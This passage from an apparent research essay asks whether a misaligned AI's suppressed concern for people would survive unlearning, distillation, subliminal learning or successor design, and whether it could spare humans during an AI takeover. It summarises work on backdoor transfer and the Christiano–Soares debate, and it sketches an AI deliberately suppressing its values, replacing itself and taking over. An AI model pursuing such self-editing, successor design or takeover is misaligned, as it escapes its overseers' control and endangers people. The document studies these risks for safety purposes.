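Suppressing old answers did little to suppress the persona. NPO, an existing method, made the Llama model much worse at reproducing its earlier rude answers, but its Target Forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 in an early test because the model was rude in new words. Other methods scored above 70 on Target Forgetting by badly damaging the model. After one of them, the judge could make sense of only 3 of 250 answers.

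Li and colleagues' method compares the activations behind a rude and a respectful answer to the same question, and averages the difference over many questions to get a direction for rudeness. They then train the weights so that an instruction to be rude no longer pushes the activations in that direction just before the model starts its answer, and so that the rest of the activations resemble those that lead to a respectful answer.

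The edited Llama model was tested in five-turn conversations, with the instruction to adopt the persona in place throughout. Target Forgetting stayed between 94.5 and 99.5 for flattery, between 86.5 and 92.0 for fabrication, and at or above 98 for the impolite, apathetic and evil personas. When the instructions and questions for the impolite persona were translated into Chinese, French, Spanish and German, the model scored 100 in each language, as it did in English. More determined attempts to draw the personas out brought back some of the flattery and fabrication.

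These results are much better than a developer could expect from a filter on rude words. But the method acts just before the first word of the answer, so it seems to be an effective block, and whatever the network used to compose rude answers may still be there. We can't tell from tests in longer conversations and new languages whether further training would undo the block.

The impolite edit also lowered the Llama model's average on general tests from 68.7 to 63.8. Flattery was harder to remove from two newer models, which scored just under 80 on Target Forgetting. An AI that wanted to be rid of its kind characters would have to decide whether a result like that justified such a drop in test scores.

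### An AI that has settled on one character

Developers chose the Assistant character for the models in these experiments without asking them, and experimenters displaced it with a few thousand examples. A reflective AI that had chosen to be a chip designer could monitor its own activations for drift and avoid the conversations that caused it. It could also look for traits connected to the ones it was about to strengthen. Hahm and colleagues found that unlearning a connected trait beforehand can prevent it from appearing, though the AI would need to know which trait to unlearn.

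The chip designer's goals might not belong to a character at all. Marks and colleagues think an AI might become less like a human character if it were trained to work with industrial sensors or run hundreds of scattered factories, and the chip designer's job is similar. But they didn't find that their account predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when training after pretraining grew substantially.

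The largest difference between a language model and an AI that plans around people may be whether the characters it portrays control what it does. A language model answers as whichever character it portrays in the Assistant's place, so portraying someone kind is enough to make it act kindly. An AI that plans around people would also need to portray them, if only to predict what they will do. It might imagine the mayor of the town in great detail, including how much she cares about the people there, and use the result to win the negotiation. Her kindness would save the town only if the AI let the imagined mayor choose the site, and a designer that had thought carefully about its own mind would probably have prevented that.

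## Whether a dormant value passes to successor systems

An AI that designs chips could probably help design a better chip designer, and it might replace itself instead of editing or monitoring itself. A different system may then be choosing the site by the time anyone builds on the town's land. In that case, the original AI's dormant concern for people could matter only if its replacement had it too.

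The AI could create a successor by copying its own weights, training them further, training a new network on its outputs, or designing a system from goals it has written down. Whether a value that doesn't show in the AI's behaviour passes to the successor depends heavily on which method it uses.

### Copies and further training

An exact copy of a system has the same dormant value at the same strength, and the same suppression in its weights. But part of the suppression may come from outside the weights, from a standing instruction or a separate monitoring program. A copy that ran without these would keep the value but lose that part of the suppression.

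Copying also gives the gate that suppresses a value more chances to open. Suppose it opens in one situation in a million. If one designer meets 1000 situations, the chance that it opens is about 0.1%. If 1000 copies each meet 1000 different situations, the chance that it opens for at least one of them is about 63%, though each opening would change only one copy's decision.

The effects of further training are harder to predict. It wore away the silenced feature in Samanta and colleagues' networks but restored the erased clauses in Kodama and colleagues'. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a dormant ability can survive even when training makes a model's outputs almost identical to those of a model that never had the ability.

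Researchers trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their predictions barely differed. When they later taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The result was the same when they used multiplication and division in place of Korean.

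A third network also learned to imitate the English-only model, but started from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how quickly they learned Korean came from their starting weights. The third network also serves as a control that never had the ability, which several of the relearning experiments described earlier lacked.

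### Why imitation can leave a value behind

Developers routinely use distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher, often to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues first suppressed the teacher models' ability to use Korean, or to multiply and divide. They used three methods: training the model to do worse on the unwanted material, training it to treat every next token in that material as equally likely, and scrambling its internal activations. Each suppressed model then taught a network of the same design that started from random weights.

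To measure what was left, the researchers trained teachers and students on the suppressed material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and compared the fastest recoveries. The teachers recovered quickly, while the students took substantially longer, in some cases nearly as long as a network trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material. For arithmetic, the students' added resistance to relearning was smaller when the teacher had scrambled activations. That teacher was a poor model to imitate, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the problems it was supposed to have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

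The formula for the two factory sites suggests why. When the gate is closed, the chip designer chooses exactly as it would if k, the strength of its concern for people, were zero. A student that starts from random weights has no such concern, and training on the designer's choices would not reward it for developing one. If the student instead starts from the designer's own weights, it already makes the same choices with the concern intact, so training has almost no error to correct and should leave the concern mostly unchanged.

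A company that distils the chip designer to save electricity could therefore excise the system's concern without deciding to, and might not notice. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's main test score but lose abilities that the test doesn't measure. The company is unlikely to test for a concern that never shows in the teacher's behaviour.

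Lee and colleagues also tried student networks part of the way between a copy and a fresh start. They set the student's initial weights to

θ = (1 − α)·θₛ + α·β·N,

where θₛ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β is the scale of the noise. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and when α and β are both 1 it starts from scratch. A larger α made the suppressed ability harder to relearn but took more computing to repair the damage. At its strongest, the method made relearning as hard as it was for a model trained on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. With α at 0.25 and no noise, a two-billion-parameter model became slower to relearn hazardous biology and hacking, but scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. An AI in a hurry might settle for a small α and attenuate its concern rather than excise it.

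Korean and long division are abilities, not values. A practical successor would also probably learn from more than its predecessor's outputs. If it started from a network pretrained on human writing, it might pick up a concern for people from that writing, as the chip designer did. It would then have its own concern to reject, even though it had not inherited its predecessor's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

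A student can also acquire a trait from its teacher's outputs when they appear unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved wolves and thought about them all the time, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. After discarding replies that contained anything else, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and the student did so in 50.4%.

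That figure depends on the prompt. The student had learned from the numbers under Qwen's standard opening instruction, which names the model and its maker. With an empty instruction, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues compare the name "Qwen" in the instruction to a gate. A trait that a successor inherited this way might stay dormant in most settings, and a test in one of those settings would miss it.

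The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues saw it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Even with LoRA, it was weak or absent when the add-on was very small or very large.

Subliminal learning depends most on whether teacher and student start from the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports none between different starting models, while *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports some, but much less than when the starting model is the same.

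A little algebra shows why a shared start matters. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the weights they both started from, and let J record how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see how far this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

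dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the step takes the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the data are about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and finds that sustained alignment of this kind passes the trait to the student.

For the chip designer, d would consist of whatever changed after the shared start. If the student starts from the designer's pretrained network, it already contains the concern that the designer learned from human writing. It would acquire the effects of the designer's later training, including the suppression, by imitation.

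The algebra also suggests that a trait wouldn't pass to the student if it changed no output on the training data, because its contribution to Jd would be zero and the student would get no push towards it. The teacher's love of wolves did affect which numbers the teacher wrote, even though those numbers never mentioned wolves.

### What exactly gets across

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in that direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, but kept the instruction to love the animal, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

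A trait that is inactive while the teacher model writes should leave little for the student model to learn. Whether a student learns a concern might therefore depend on whether the designer leaves it out of its deliberation or blocks it at the point of action. A blocked concern would still be active inside the network. If the block only stopped the designer from making kind choices, the concern could still affect small details of a blueprint, and a student might learn it from those details.

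A teacher model can pass on a preoccupation without passing on its attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers told to love something with teachers told to hate it. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, against 8% for the original model. The attitude did pass for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named as a favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher. An AI system that disliked its own concern for people might likewise pass on a preoccupation with people to a successor it designed, and it is hard to guess whether the successor would care about them.

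The designer could check whether a dormant value has passed to a successor. Amjith and colleagues looked for each student's trait by comparing the changes in the student's weights with the original model's representations of 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

### How later training changes an inherited trace

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied what happens after a student model stops training on a teacher's data. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, usually keeps a running average of recent gradients. Xu trained one student on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on numbers from a neutral one, then copied only the running average from the first into the second. This didn't immediately change the second student's outputs, but as it continued training on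 data from neither teacher, its weights and activations drifted away from those of an untouched copy. Copying the weights as well reproduced the full effect on behaviour.

The trace's effect on the student's preference for owls depended on what the student learned next. Xu started from the same stored difference and continued training in three ways, designed to push the preference in different directions. Relative to a matching student without the trace, the score for preferring owls changed by an average of −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. With ordinary training data in random order, the change was positive in 29 of 42 runs and negative in 13. An inherited trace of concern for people could therefore make a successor less kind, depending on its later training.

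These short experiments used models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. The tests of lasting effects on preference mostly ran for eight further updates and never more than sixteen. With a common setting, a gradient's share of the running average falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 updates, although the changes it has already made to the weights remain. Resuming training with the optimizer intact would carry the average over, but copying only the weights would not.

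### Whether a suppressed trait would pass

None of these teachers had suppressed its trait. The closest test is in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), where the teachers were given a backdoor. They answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case they refused at least 98.5% of the time.

Some students learned from the teachers' written answers to ordinary questions, and others from the probabilities the teachers gave to each possible next token. The table shows how often each student refused when the trigger was a combination of three common words.

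| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | Trained on answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on the teachers' written output (answers or number lists) refused 1.72% of the time across all four triggers, slightly less than the 2.19% before distillation. The backdoor didn't pass to these students, but it often passed to students trained on the teachers' probabilities, even smaller models with different starting weights.

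Probabilities can reveal a gate that is slightly open. Suppose the chip designer's gate is a tenth open, so that site b scores 9.95 instead of 9.9. The designer still picks site a every time, so a student that sees only its picks learns nothing about the concern. But if the designer converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax, the probability of site b rises from 47.5% to 48.75%, and a student trained to match those probabilities could learn from the difference.

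The common words in the trigger also appear in ordinary questions, so the teachers' gates may have opened a little during distillation. This is less likely to explain the results for the made-up word "BadMagic", which still produced 41.5% refusals in Gemma-4B after training on probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and the finding for written outputs may not generalize. According to Amjith and colleagues, later work by Dubiński and colleagues shows that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors.

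These teachers were trained to have a backdoor, which differs from a value that a model has rejected and been trained to lose. To test that case directly, researchers could train a trait into a model, suppress it until it no longer showed, and then train students on number lists the model wrote. The students would start from the weights the model had before it learned the trait. A control group would learn from a teacher that never had the trait. If the first group showed the trait, or learned it faster than the control group when taught it, the trait had passed to them while suppressed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

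### Successors designed from explicit goals

If the chip designer wrote a complete list of goals for its successor and built a system that pursued only those, the successor would share the designer's concern for people only if the list included it. The designer could therefore excise the concern by leaving it out, without finding the internal structure that produced it. The successor would also lack any value the designer endorsed but had failed to put into words.

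Nobody currently knows how to build a capable system without training, so a successor would probably still need it, and its predecessor might grade its work. Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's hidden trait can reach a student through the judge's scores alone, even though the student trains only on its own outputs and never sees the judge's writing. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in reward between judges. The trait was affecting the scores, so a dormant value that never changed a score would presumably not be passed on.

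The written goals might also refer back to the designer, for instance by requiring the successor to choose the site the designer would have chosen. The successor would then need to know which situation to assume, because the designer picks site a when it is working on its blueprints and site b when it has just met the townspeople.

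## Whether surviving kindness would be the right kind and could change an outcome

Suppose the chip designer's concern for people survives, in the designer or in a successor, and one day affects a choice again. This would help people only if they were still alive and the concern led the AI to do something they wanted.

Nobody seems to have examined this question for a value that an AI has rejected and suppressed. The closest debate is about whether a misaligned AI would have any kindness at all. Its main text is an exchange between Paul Christiano and Nate Soares in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argued that AIs would not automatically share the human wish for all sorts of minds to flourish. Christiano accepted that, but he objected to a stronger claim that he found in the post's tone and in Yudkowsky's public arguments, that an AI would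 care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano defines kindness as caring about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. In his example, someone who only liked the look of cows would gladly swap them for better-looking cow-shaped objects. People also care a little about the actual cows, and would rather not do something to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood it. Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping such agents get what they want.

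He thinks humans collectively would spend much more than a millionth. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds that confidence odd because the only smart minds anyone has observed are at least a million times kinder.

Soares grants that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to their preferences in precisely the right way, so even very slight kindness might be enough to change the outcome. In a comment on another of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

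His main reason to expect some kindness is that minds shaped by evolution or training have messy preferences, and each one is another chance for kindness to appear. He gives no formula, but if a mind has n independent preferences and each has a probability p of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each preference has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, a mind with 1000 preferences has about a 0.1% chance of some kindness, and a mind with a million preferences has a 63% chance. Extra preferences raise the chance less if they tend to come out alike.

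Selection would do little to remove a trait this small, because an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources on kindness is at almost no disadvantage against one that spends nothing. Christiano concludes that the answer depends on accidents of how minds form, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

One objection is that kindness is a human quirk, like a love of art, which people expect to find elsewhere only because they have it. Christiano agrees about art, but any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so humans aren't asking only because they are kind themselves. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a list of about ten accidents, including our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list supports his view, because many separate factors tend to average out, which makes humans less likely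 to be an extreme case. AI training has comparable factors, since models learn to imitate people who are known to be kind and developers expect the models to seem kind.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and might have made them less kind if it had kept optimising them as they grew smarter. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as the AIs grow smarter. He thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would stop being kind.

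He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, through conflict, out of spite, or because sparing them would take a lot of resources. He also considers bargaining a more important reason for an AI to spare people than any kindness of its own.

The human record is mixed too. One reader of the exchange pointed out that people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them. Christiano had already said that people kill cows when it helps them achieve something else. People can do this and still care slightly about cows, but then slight kindness protects the weak only when protecting them requires almost no sacrifice.

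### The many ways to satisfy a preference

Soares accepts that an AI might care, in some sense, about satisfying the preferences of weak agents. He calls this "pseudokindness" and doubts that most versions of it would be good for anyone.

An AI might grant every person's wishes within a budget, and only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it isn't clear whether that would involve letting the baby grow up. Adults are inconsistent too, and could agree to every step of a path that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Soares thinks that doing right by people takes something like their coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and were wiser. He is sure an AI could work this out, but doubts it would care about this version of their preferences rather than one of the others.

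He also thinks an AI could easily divert a small budget for kindness to something similar that it likes better. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. He suspects most people would treat a young alien species similarly, so he doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense.

The chip designer could have this problem even with the gate fully open. Site b, where it leaves the town alone, scores 9.9 on endorsed value plus 0.5 for kindness, or 10.4. Suppose it could instead alter the residents so that they loved making chips. If this raised the endorsed value to 9.97 and reduced the kindness score by a tenth, to 0.45, the total would be 9.97 + 0.45 = 10.42. The AI would alter them, and its concern for people would have contributed to the decision.

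Christiano replies that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. He asks Soares to imagine a weaker species wondering whether humans are about to murder them all. The humans have no reason to kill them, can talk to them and care about them a tiny bit. Such humans would not need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid doing something as bad as murder. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy. Another participant adds that helpers who are afraid of getting it wrong can always leave the aliens alone.

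This persuaded Soares a little. He said he was moving towards the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some way it preferred, instead of killing them. But he committed only to a chance of at least one in 1000.

Christiano is more convincing about survival, because not wanting to die is one of the simplest and most obvious human preferences, and most ways of caring about what people want would include it. But Soares has the stronger argument about what happens to the survivors. A good life over thousands of years depends on many more choices, and an AI could get any of them wrong.

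### Whether kindness survives being thought about

Oliver Habryka, who also joined the exchange, thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would care about existing people in a way that we would recognise. Even if it did, he expects the concept to break down as the AI becomes more powerful and thinks harder about it. He suspects that after enough reflection he might himself stop favouring beings who are alive now over those who could exist instead. An AI might likewise direct its kindness at an idealised version of a person and find actual people a poor match.

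Christiano took this as a claim about what humans would want if they thought for longer, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also found the claim implausible. He expects most people would want, on reflection, to keep alive anyone who objected to dying.

Habryka felt they had missed his point, since he wasn't predicting that people would become harsher. He compared their position to that of someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that future people do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. People stopped caring about the spirits because they no longer found "spirits" a useful way to describe the world, not because they were selfish. They could also stop finding "agent", "preference" and "existing" useful.

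Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would notice if its reflection was heading somewhere horrifying and would steer away. That is a good answer if kindness influences the AI's reflection, but not if it is suppressed, because suppression would keep the concern out of the deliberation it would have to influence.

### Some human values, or all of them at a low weight

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who hope for a little kindness from an AI confuse two kinds of partial success, an AI that has all human values at a low weight and an AI that has only some of them.

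To see the difference, write the AI's utility as

U = A + w·H,

where A covers everything else it wants, H is the full set of human values in the right balance, and w is a very small weight. Once more resources add almost nothing to A, the AI spends what is left on H. It spends it well, because H includes everything people care about.

If we remove the preference for novelty from H, the AI finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. A higher w wouldn't help, because it would only produce more repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this particular outcome, since engineers who could instil everything except novelty could almost certainly instil that too before releasing the AI. They use the example to argue that an AI with most human values is not nearly as good as one that holds all of them weakly.

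They also expect an AI's preferences to distort each other, as human ones do. People want to preserve nature, but if they could, they would probably remove some of its horrors, such as larvae that eat their way through living flesh. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. And "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might hold humanity to the value systems of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or it might count all animals as people of nearly equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

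*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* accepts that training on human writing makes human-like concerns more probable. It compares this to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but still leaves them hopeless.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that if an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to humans, unless the goals put some real weight on something that is exactly right. But he thinks training on human text matters more than the monkey example would imply. A model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before its motives take their final form, so those concepts can shape the motives. Early humans, by contrast,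 had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could never have made them want to maximise it.

Carlsmith argues mainly that motives about actions can tolerate more error than motives about the long-term future. Image classifiers misclassify some doctored pictures that would fool no human, yet they can still be reliable enough on the pictures they encounter. Similarly, an AI's reluctance to harm people might be rather alien and still hold it back in every situation it met. He is writing mainly about AIs that follow people's instructions, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans.

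The distinction is useful for the chip designer because its concern could return in either form. Almost every detail would matter if it returned as a plan for the future of humanity, but even a crude reluctance to kill anyone could save the town. However, Carlsmith also mentions the worry that an AI with long-term goals will look for the nearest plan its scruples allow. An AI reluctant to kill the residents might freeze them indefinitely instead.

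### What suppression might do to the value

None of these writers discusses a value that an AI has suppressed. One could infer two opposite effects from their arguments, but nobody has tested either inference.

Suppression might protect the value. The distortion that Yudkowsky and Soares expect happens only if the AI's preferences affect one another, and the fraying that Habryka expects happens only if the AI thinks about what kindness is. Neither does much to a concern that the AI leaves out of its deliberation. If the chip designer stopped consulting its concern in the first year, the concern might survive a century later in much the form the AI learned from human writing, where kindness usually means helping particular people with things they have asked for. If the AI had instead endorsed and refined the concern all along, it might by then have turned into something that no human would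 recognise.

Competition would also be less of a threat. Christiano argues that there is almost no selection against tiny amounts of kindness. A fully suppressed concern would be selected against only for the storage it uses, because it would never cause the AI to give anything up.

This protection is incomplete, though, because the concern refers to people through concepts that the AI also uses for other purposes, and those concepts will keep changing. If the designer comes to classify any program that pursues a goal as a person, an untouched concern for persons might return as a concern for the designer's own factory software.

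The same isolation might leave the value crude. People learn to be kind partly by getting it wrong. A child gives his diabetic grandmother a box of chocolates, sees what happens and chooses a better gift the next year. A concern that has never guided a plan gets no such correction. It might return as a simple urge to grant requests, in a mind powerful enough to grant almost any of them. Soares imagines careless people ruining themselves by having their requests granted in this way.

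The concern might be crude when it first returned, but a capable AI could quickly correct some of that. Once the concern was no longer suppressed, it could draw on everything the AI knew about people, including that they often regret their wishes and that the AI can ask them before acting. But refining the concern would also bring it into contact with the AI's other values, which could then begin to distort it, perhaps within a year.

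Crude concern could be enough for mere survival. Huckleberry Finn had no theory of what he owed Jim, but the sympathy he rejected still kept Jim from the slave hunters. Jim needed only one thing from Huck at that moment, though. People living for centuries under a powerful AI would need many things from it, some of which would conflict.

### How much concern would be enough, and when

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people alive and have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. They are useful here mainly because they separate three causes of death, which a weak concern would affect very differently.

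| Cause of death | Greenblatt's guess | Could a tiny motive to spare people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans | 25% chance that it kills a large share of people, 15% chance of extinction | Often |
| The takeover itself | If expansion doesn't cause extinction, kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction | Unlikely |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 8% chance of many deaths, 4% chance of extinction | Unlikely |

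Keeping people alive during the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month. Greenblatt thinks this would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by less than a billionth. But killing people during the takeover might significantly improve the AI's chance of winning.

A version of the earlier formula makes the gap clear. Measure everything as a share of what the AI could eventually have. A concern of strength k, behind a gate that is open by g, leads the AI to spare people if

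g·k > c,

where c is the cost of sparing them. Let k be a millionth. During the expansion c is a billionth, so any gate more than a thousandth open is enough. If killing people would raise the AI's chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, c is a hundredth, and even a fully open gate is nowhere near enough. At that stage, the concern could still decide between two takeover plans that were almost equally likely to work, one of which killed fewer people.

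*I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a comment on Greenblatt's notes, objects to measuring concern as a share. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might much prefer an extra galaxy, even if that were only a billionth of what it could reach. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of resources, however many the AI had. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. But he thinks the kind of caring he meant is fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

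The chip designer's concern could be of either kind. If its strength is fixed in absolute terms, it matters less as more galaxies come within reach. A concern strong enough to move one factory might then have no effect on an interstellar expansion.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't suffice at about 20%. It might fail because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got round to such a minor priority. Most of the 85% doesn't depend on kindness alone. In the discussion of his notes, he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50% and said trade with others who wanted humans alive was the more important reason an AI might spare them.

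A reader who commented on the notes put the chance that training would produce a useful kindness at about 1%. He argued that if developers had managed to instil the right sort of care, there would probably have been no takeover, so a takeover is evidence that they failed. This argument is strong against a kindness the AI endorses but weaker against a dormant one, because an AI might have had the right sort of care, suppressed it, and then taken over.

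The reader's point also makes the takeover itself important, and kindness might have very little time to affect what happens during it. John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt published in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because humans would fight back. He thinks industrial growth is unlikely to kill a passive population by accident, since the AI would first have to disempower everyone almost instantly. If he is right, most of the killing would happen in a conflict, when sparing people would greatly hinder the AI, and everyone might be dead before a weak concern for them returned.

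### Five conditions

For a dormant concern to save people, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The concern survives suppression, later training and any replacement of the system.
2. Something reactivates it.
3. This happens before the AI does irreversible harm.
4. The concern then controls what the AI does, despite whatever the AI has set up to guard against it.
5. What it leads the AI to do is good for humans.

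If each condition had a one-half chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 1/32, or about 3%. If the last condition's chance were 1% instead, the total would be about 0.06%. These figures are only illustrative because nobody knows the real chances, and dividing almost any outcome into enough conditions can make it look improbable. But they show how much depends on the last condition, on which Christiano and Soares disagree most.

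The total would also cover only the chance that people are saved in this particular way. An AI might spare them out of a kindness it endorsed, or as part of a trade, without meeting the first four conditions.

The third and fourth conditions are in tension. A concern that returns before the takeover could prevent every death, but that might mean giving up the takeover, and a weak concern could never outweigh that. A concern that returns afterwards only has to outweigh a small sacrifice. By then, though, the AI has had longer to get better at suppressing the concern, and people may no longer be able to do anything that would bring it back.

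The fourth condition is also harder to meet than it would be for a single decision, because the AI's concern for people has to prevail every time. Suppose that on each day for a year the AI could clear the whole Earth for its factories, and that its concern has a 99% chance of stopping it each day. If the days are independent, the chance that people survive the year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%.

Even one hour with its concern for people in control could be enough if the AI used it to do something lasting. It might write protection for people into the goals of every successor, or give people control of a system that it couldn't easily take back. To protect people from its chip plans, it could use the same devices it could have used earlier to protect those plans from its concern, such as a signed contract or a locked program. How well this worked would depend on whether the AI had foreseen it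 and limited what it could commit itself to.

### Spite from the same texts

The books and letters that taught an AI about kindness also describe revenge, cruelty and contempt. In a footnote to their discussion of weak preferences, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that picked up a little of everything would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the preferences people speak well of. Likewise, if damage or a strange situation could revive a suppressed concern for people, it might also revive a suppressed wish to hurt them.

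In the simplest case, one gate holds back both the AI's kindness and a spite of strength s that favors exactly the opposite outcomes. Opening the gate then adds g·(k − s)·K(x) to each option's score. If the two are equally strong, they cancel and the town is no better off. If the spite is stronger, people are safer with the gate closed.

The stakes may also be unequal. Suppose that people would die without a revival, and that their deaths count as 0, a good future as 1, and a future in which the AI keeps them alive to hurt them as −10. With these invented numbers, a revival is worth hoping for only if the good future is more than ten times as likely as the cruel one. Spite that only made the AI want people dead would change the outcome less, since the AI was going to kill them anyway.

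Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people. Humans are prominent in its training, so it might well end up with odd preferences about them, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than caring in this way about the people who happen to be alive. This is as much a reason to doubt that the AI would endorse kindness as to doubt that it would endorse spite, and it resembles Habryka's argument. It also doesn't rule out dormant spite, which the AI might have rejected for the same reason as its kindness without removing either.

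There are better reasons to think kindness and cruelty might not return together. Developers reward models for being considerate and train them not to be cruel, so kindness may start out stronger. Different things may also hold the two traits back. In the chip designer, the developers' training would hold back the cruelty, and the AI's own later efforts would hold back the concern. Undoing only the AI's efforts would release the concern alone, while further training that wore away the developers' work could release the cruelty instead.

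What reactivates a suppressed value probably matters too. Training on bad advice brought out a malicious character in GPT-4o, and training on a small number of good examples restored benign behaviour. It would be inconsistent to treat the recovery as grounds for hope without also treating the malicious character as a warning. Carlsmith similarly criticises people who count an AI's strange misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count its good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

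Researchers could test part of this on current models. They could train one to be both generous and vindictive, suppress both traits by the same method, and record which traits returned after friendly letters, after insults, and after training on unrelated work. Comparing it with a matching model that had never had either trait would help distinguish a trait that returned from one the model learned anew.

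The results for insults might be the most important. A friendly letter from the town resembles texts in which people are kind to each other, but if Levin is right that humans would fight back, the AI would be choosing whether to spare them in the middle of a war, after they had tried to destroy it. Human writing about war includes mercy to defeated enemies but also a great deal of revenge, and an AI that had suppressed both would be in the situation most likely to remind it of either.
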